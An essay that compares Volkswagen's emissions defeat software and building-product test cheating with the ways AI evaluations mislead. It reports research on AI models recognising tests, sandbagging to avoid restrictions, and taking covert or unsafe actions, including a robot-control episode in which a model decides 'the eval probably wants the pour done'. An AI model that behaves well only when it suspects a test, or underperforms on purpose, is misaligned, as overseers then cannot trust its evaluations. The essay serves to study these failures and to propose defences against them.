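Celotex had to change the design of its test wall before it would pass, whereas Volkswagen used software to adjust its cars automatically during tests. American regulators tested diesel cars on rollers, where the wheels turn but nobody steers, and followed a fixed pattern of speeds. Volkswagen's software checked the steering wheel, the speed, the air pressure and how long the engine had been running. If these matched the laboratory test, it turned the pollution controls fully on. On the road it turned them down, and the cars then emitted up to 40 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides.

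A better laboratory test would not necessarily have caught this, because the software behaved well in exactly the conditions that the regulator specified. Engineers at West Virginia University discovered the problem while working for the International Council on Clean Transportation, a research group. They put portable instruments in three diesel cars, drove them on ordinary roads and published the results in 2014.

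| Car | Nitrogen oxides on the road, compared with the legal limit |
|---|---|
| Volkswagen Jetta | 15 to 35 times |
| Volkswagen Passat | 5 to 20 times |
| BMW X5 | Mostly within it |

Both Volkswagens had met the limit when tested on rollers. Portable instruments are less precise than a laboratory's, but they are precise enough to detect a twentyfold difference. The BMW made the finding much stronger because it showed that ordinary driving alone could not explain the gap.

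Volkswagen blamed technical problems and recalled the cars, but the recall barely helped. In August 2015 an employee defied supervisors' instructions and told Californian officials that software made the cars run differently in tests than in normal driving. The company admitted this the next month. About 11 million cars worldwide had the software.

The European Union added a road test in 2017. The test first allowed cars to emit 2.1 times the laboratory limit and later 1.43 times, partly because the instruments used on the road are less precise. A check in real conditions usually needs a tolerance like this, and a manufacturer can cheat by a small amount without exceeding it.

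### Counting fakes by type

Biometric testers design their methods on the assumption that someone might cheat. ISO/IEC 30107-3 is the standard for testing whether a system can detect a "presentation attack", such as a printed photo held up to a camera or a silicone copy of a fingerprint. The laboratory makes the fakes itself and groups them into "species" by how it made them. It reports how often the system mistook fakes for real people, separately for each species, and how often it rejected real people as fakes.

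The standard rightly offers no overall security score, since an average can hide an attack method that often works. Suppose a laboratory shows a camera 900 printed photos and 100 silicone masks. None of the photos fool the camera, but 40 of the masks do. The average success rate is 4%, but a criminal who learns about the masks will succeed 40% of the time. An average would make sense only if attackers picked their methods at random.

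AI developers should likewise report a filter's failures by type of attack as well as by language, for example with separate results for role-play and for dangerous requests split into harmless-looking steps. But the method covers only the kinds of fake that somebody thought to make. The standard also excludes fake video fed directly into the software instead of shown to the camera, which CEN covered in a separate specification in 2024. AI testing has a further problem because the product itself may behave differently under test, whereas in biometrics the adversary is always outside the product.

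### Three ways an AI score can mislead

The simplest problem is contamination, where test questions or their answers leak into a model's training data. The model can then recite an answer it could not have worked out. This often happens by accident, because developers train on vast amounts of text from the web. Testers can detect it by writing new questions of the same difficulty and comparing a model's scores on the old and new sets. Zhang and colleagues at Scale AI did this in 2024 for a popular set of school mathematics problems. Some models scored up to 8 percentage points lower on about 1,200 new problems, while the best models of the time showed little sign of having memorised the old ones.

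Developers can also choose favourable conditions. In April 2025 Meta entered a version of its Llama 4 model tuned for conversation in Chatbot Arena, a site where visitors vote for the better of two anonymous answers. That version came second, but the one Meta released to the public ranked far lower. This closely resembles what Kingspan did with its foam, although Meta labelled its entry as experimental. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh et al., 2025) found that Meta had privately tried 27 variants on the site before the launch.

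Trying many variants raises the best score even if no variant is better than another. If 27 equally good models each get a score with a standard error of 10 points, the highest score will on average be about 20 points above their true level. If the top model really is better than the others, some of its lead will be genuine, but readers can't tell how much unless the company discloses the other 26 results.

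A developer could avoid both of these problems by keeping the questions secret and reporting every result, but still get a misleading score because the model recognised the evaluation. Researchers call this evaluation awareness. It resembles Volkswagen's software, except that nobody has to program it. A model trained on text about AI testing and on many test-like tasks may learn to tell such tasks apart from ordinary work.

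### How often models recognise a test

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by more than 100 independent experts, concluded from evidence up to December 2025 that models were distinguishing tests from real use more often. It quotes reasoning that OpenAI's o3 model produced during one evaluation, which raised the possibility that this was "a test scenario". It also describes experiments in which models scored lower than usual on capability tests after learning that high scores would lead to restrictions. Such deliberate underperformance, known as sandbagging, would defeat a test for dangerous abilities.

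One way to measure whether a model can recognize tests is to show it a transcript and ask whether it comes from one. Needham and colleagues did this in 2025 with 1,000 prompts and transcripts from 61 sources. Given one test and one real conversation, the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, would rate the test as more test-like 83% of the time. Guessing would give 50%, and the human comparison group reached 92%. *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) cites work in which Claude Sonnet 3.7 often identified the exact purpose of alignment tests it was given.

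But a model that can answer this question when asked may not have been thinking about it while it worked. Developers therefore also count how often a model mentions a test in its reasoning without prompting. The two measures can move in opposite directions. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026) cites results from Britain's AI Security Institute for two successive Claude models.

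| | Claude Opus 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Identified a test when asked afterwards | 12.5% | 45.5% |
| Mentioned a test unprompted | 11.0% | 2.3% |

Anyone who looked only at the second row would have thought the problem was going away. These models are now several releases old, but readers could make the same mistake with any developer that reports only unprompted mentions.

Researchers have therefore looked inside models for signs that they recognize tests. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, studied six models whose weights anyone can download. In each model, a simple statistical detector applied to internal activity separated test prompts from real ones better than chance. Yet at least 93.9% of each model's answers contained no sign that the model had recognized a test, and the internal signal barely predicted which answers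 contained one. The detector may have partly picked up differences in style, since the real prompts came from users' chats and the test prompts from benchmarks.

Donnelly and colleagues tested whether such detectors work by training a model to put a section sign in its reply whenever it took a prompt for an evaluation, without mentioning this in its reasoning. The sign gave them a known answer to check the detectors against. It appeared in 99.7% of the model's replies to MMLU, a well-known multiple-choice exam, and in 5% of its replies to a set of harmful requests, but almost never in tests where the model acted as an agent. None of the three families of detection methods they tried could reliably predict the sign from the model's internal activity, even though the model relied on fairly obvious cues. The result is discouraging for anyone hoping to certify that a model had not noticed its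 test.

### Whether recognition changes behaviour

Recognising a test matters only if it changes how a model behaves, and the evidence on that is mixed. In 2025, Schoen and colleagues, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, trained o3 not to act covertly, and the share of test cases with covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4%. But the model's reasoning often referred to being tested, and removing those thoughts made covert actions more common, so some of the improvement may have come from recognising the tests. Donnelly and colleagues also cite a study of open models in which adding or removing such thoughts had at most small effects.

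The *SayDo* benchmark (November 2026) tests whether models controlling simulated robots carry out hazardous tasks. Among episodes with visible reasoning, models seemed to suspect an evaluation in 19% of single exchanges but 6% of longer runs in which they controlled the robot step by step. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24% of the episodes where it seemed suspicious and 39% of the others. This doesn't prove that suspicion made it safer, because more obvious dangers may also look more like tests. Suspicion can also lead to unsafe actions. In one episode, a model considered that refusing might be the right response to a simulated test, then decided that "the eval probably wants the pour done", and poured.

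Differences in how models interpret a test's purpose may explain some of this disagreement. *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal* (2026) links compliance to cases where a model interprets the test as a test of its capabilities. It advises testers to report how a model interprets a test as well as how often it detects one. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) found that six measures of awareness barely agreed, so a single "awareness rate" doesn't mean much.

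Suppose, all the same, that the DeepSeek figures reflect cause and effect. If the model suspects a test in 20% of episodes, its measured rate of unsafe actions is

0.2 × 24% + 0.8 × 39% = 36%

If a later version suspects a test 90% of the time, the measured rate falls to 25.5%. The developer could announce that unsafe behaviour was down by almost a third, even though the rate in real use, when the model does not suspect a test, was still 39%. Heidari and colleagues report that one outside evaluator declined to assess a frontier model's alignment because the model mentioned being tested so often that the results would have been unreliable.

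### Keeping tests secret and changing them

The obvious remedy for contamination is to keep test questions secret, as NIST does with the photos it withholds from face recognition companies. Replacing the questions regularly also limits the damage if some leak, but it makes scores from different years harder to compare, so testers should run old and new questions side by side for a while.

Keeping a test secret does much less to stop a model from recognising that it is being tested. A model can recognise a multiple-choice exam it has never seen, just as Volkswagen's software would have recognised the rollers in a new laboratory. Testers therefore also have to remove the clues that distinguish a test from real use. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* recommends rewriting tests in the style of real use, varying their templates and adding harmless control prompts. Testers could also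 start from real requests, with users' permission, and change only the detail that matters to the test.

This will work better for everyday failings than for catastrophic ones. A tester can easily imitate an office worker who asks for help with a spreadsheet. An unguarded way into a power station's controls is much harder to fake convincingly. Such opportunities are rare in real use and common in tests, so a capable model is more likely to identify the scenario as a test.

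Researchers can also try to switch off a model's suspicion that it is being tested, by adjusting the internal activity associated with it, and see whether the model's behaviour gets worse. An engineer might similarly feed Volkswagen's software a false signal from the steering wheel. If the behaviour does get worse, the original result overstated how well the model behaves. If nothing changes, the researchers may have adjusted the wrong activity, and work by Donnelly and colleagues suggests that this is a real possibility.

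### Disclosing every run

A rule requiring companies to disclose every test, including failed and abandoned ones, would have exposed Arconic's cassette result, Celotex's first wall and Kingspan's trial foam. An AI developer that already kept complete logs, as Good Laboratory Practice would require, would only have to add the model version used in each run. The developer should also confirm that the tested version is the one it will release, or list the differences.

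Developers run automated tests constantly during training, so a regulator that demanded every result could receive more data than it can review. A more practical rule would require a complete machine-readable log and a short summary of every run on a release candidate, and give the regulator the right to inspect the rest. Outsiders currently see much less than this. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that developers know how their models did in internal evaluations and what safety problems arose, but keep much of this private.

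Full disclosure prevents a company from hiding bad results, but it doesn't help if the model behaved well in every run because it recognised them all as tests. Even a complete and accurate log would then be misleading about how the model behaves outside testing.

### Checking behaviour in real use

Comparing a model's behaviour in tests with a sample of its real work is the nearest equivalent of putting instruments in a car. If a coding agent conceals a mistake in 1 test in 1,000 but in 1 real task in 50, something is wrong with the tests. Reviewers would need to protect users' privacy. They would also need to compare similar tasks, since real work may be harder. A second model that behaves the same in both settings would help to rule out that explanation, as the BMW did.

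Like other monitoring after release, this suits failures that are common and limited, and it can't cover a model that people have downloaded. Another difficulty is that, unlike Volkswagen's cars, a model that can reason about monitoring might behave well wherever it expects reviewers to look.

If a model can never be sure that nobody is watching, it has a reason to behave well all the time, and the tests are informative after all. But this depends on the model staying unsure. It could behave well for years and then act differently in a situation it is confident no tester could have staged.

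### Protecting people who speak up

In both scandals, employees knew what was happening. Arconic's British sales representative warned senior colleagues in 2006 that the company was misleading the market about its fire certificates. In 2013 the junior manager in charge of Celotex's project wrote that "realistically our product shouldn't be used behind most cladding panels". Neither warning reached the public in time. A Volkswagen employee told a regulator, and the company confessed within weeks.

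Legal protection makes such disclosures more likely and costs little compared with a new testing regime. California's SB 53 protects certain employees of large AI developers who report catastrophic risks. For protection to be useful, the regulator also needs the power to demand test records and staff who can understand a technical complaint. Outside testers and contractors should have the same protection as employees, since they may be the first to see that a company has left out a result.

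A whistleblower can reveal that a company hid a failed run, trained on the test questions or sent testers a special version. Somebody at Volkswagen had written the software that detected when a car was on test rollers, and could have explained it to a regulator. But if a model learns to recognise tests during training, without anyone intending it, there may be no employee who knows about it.
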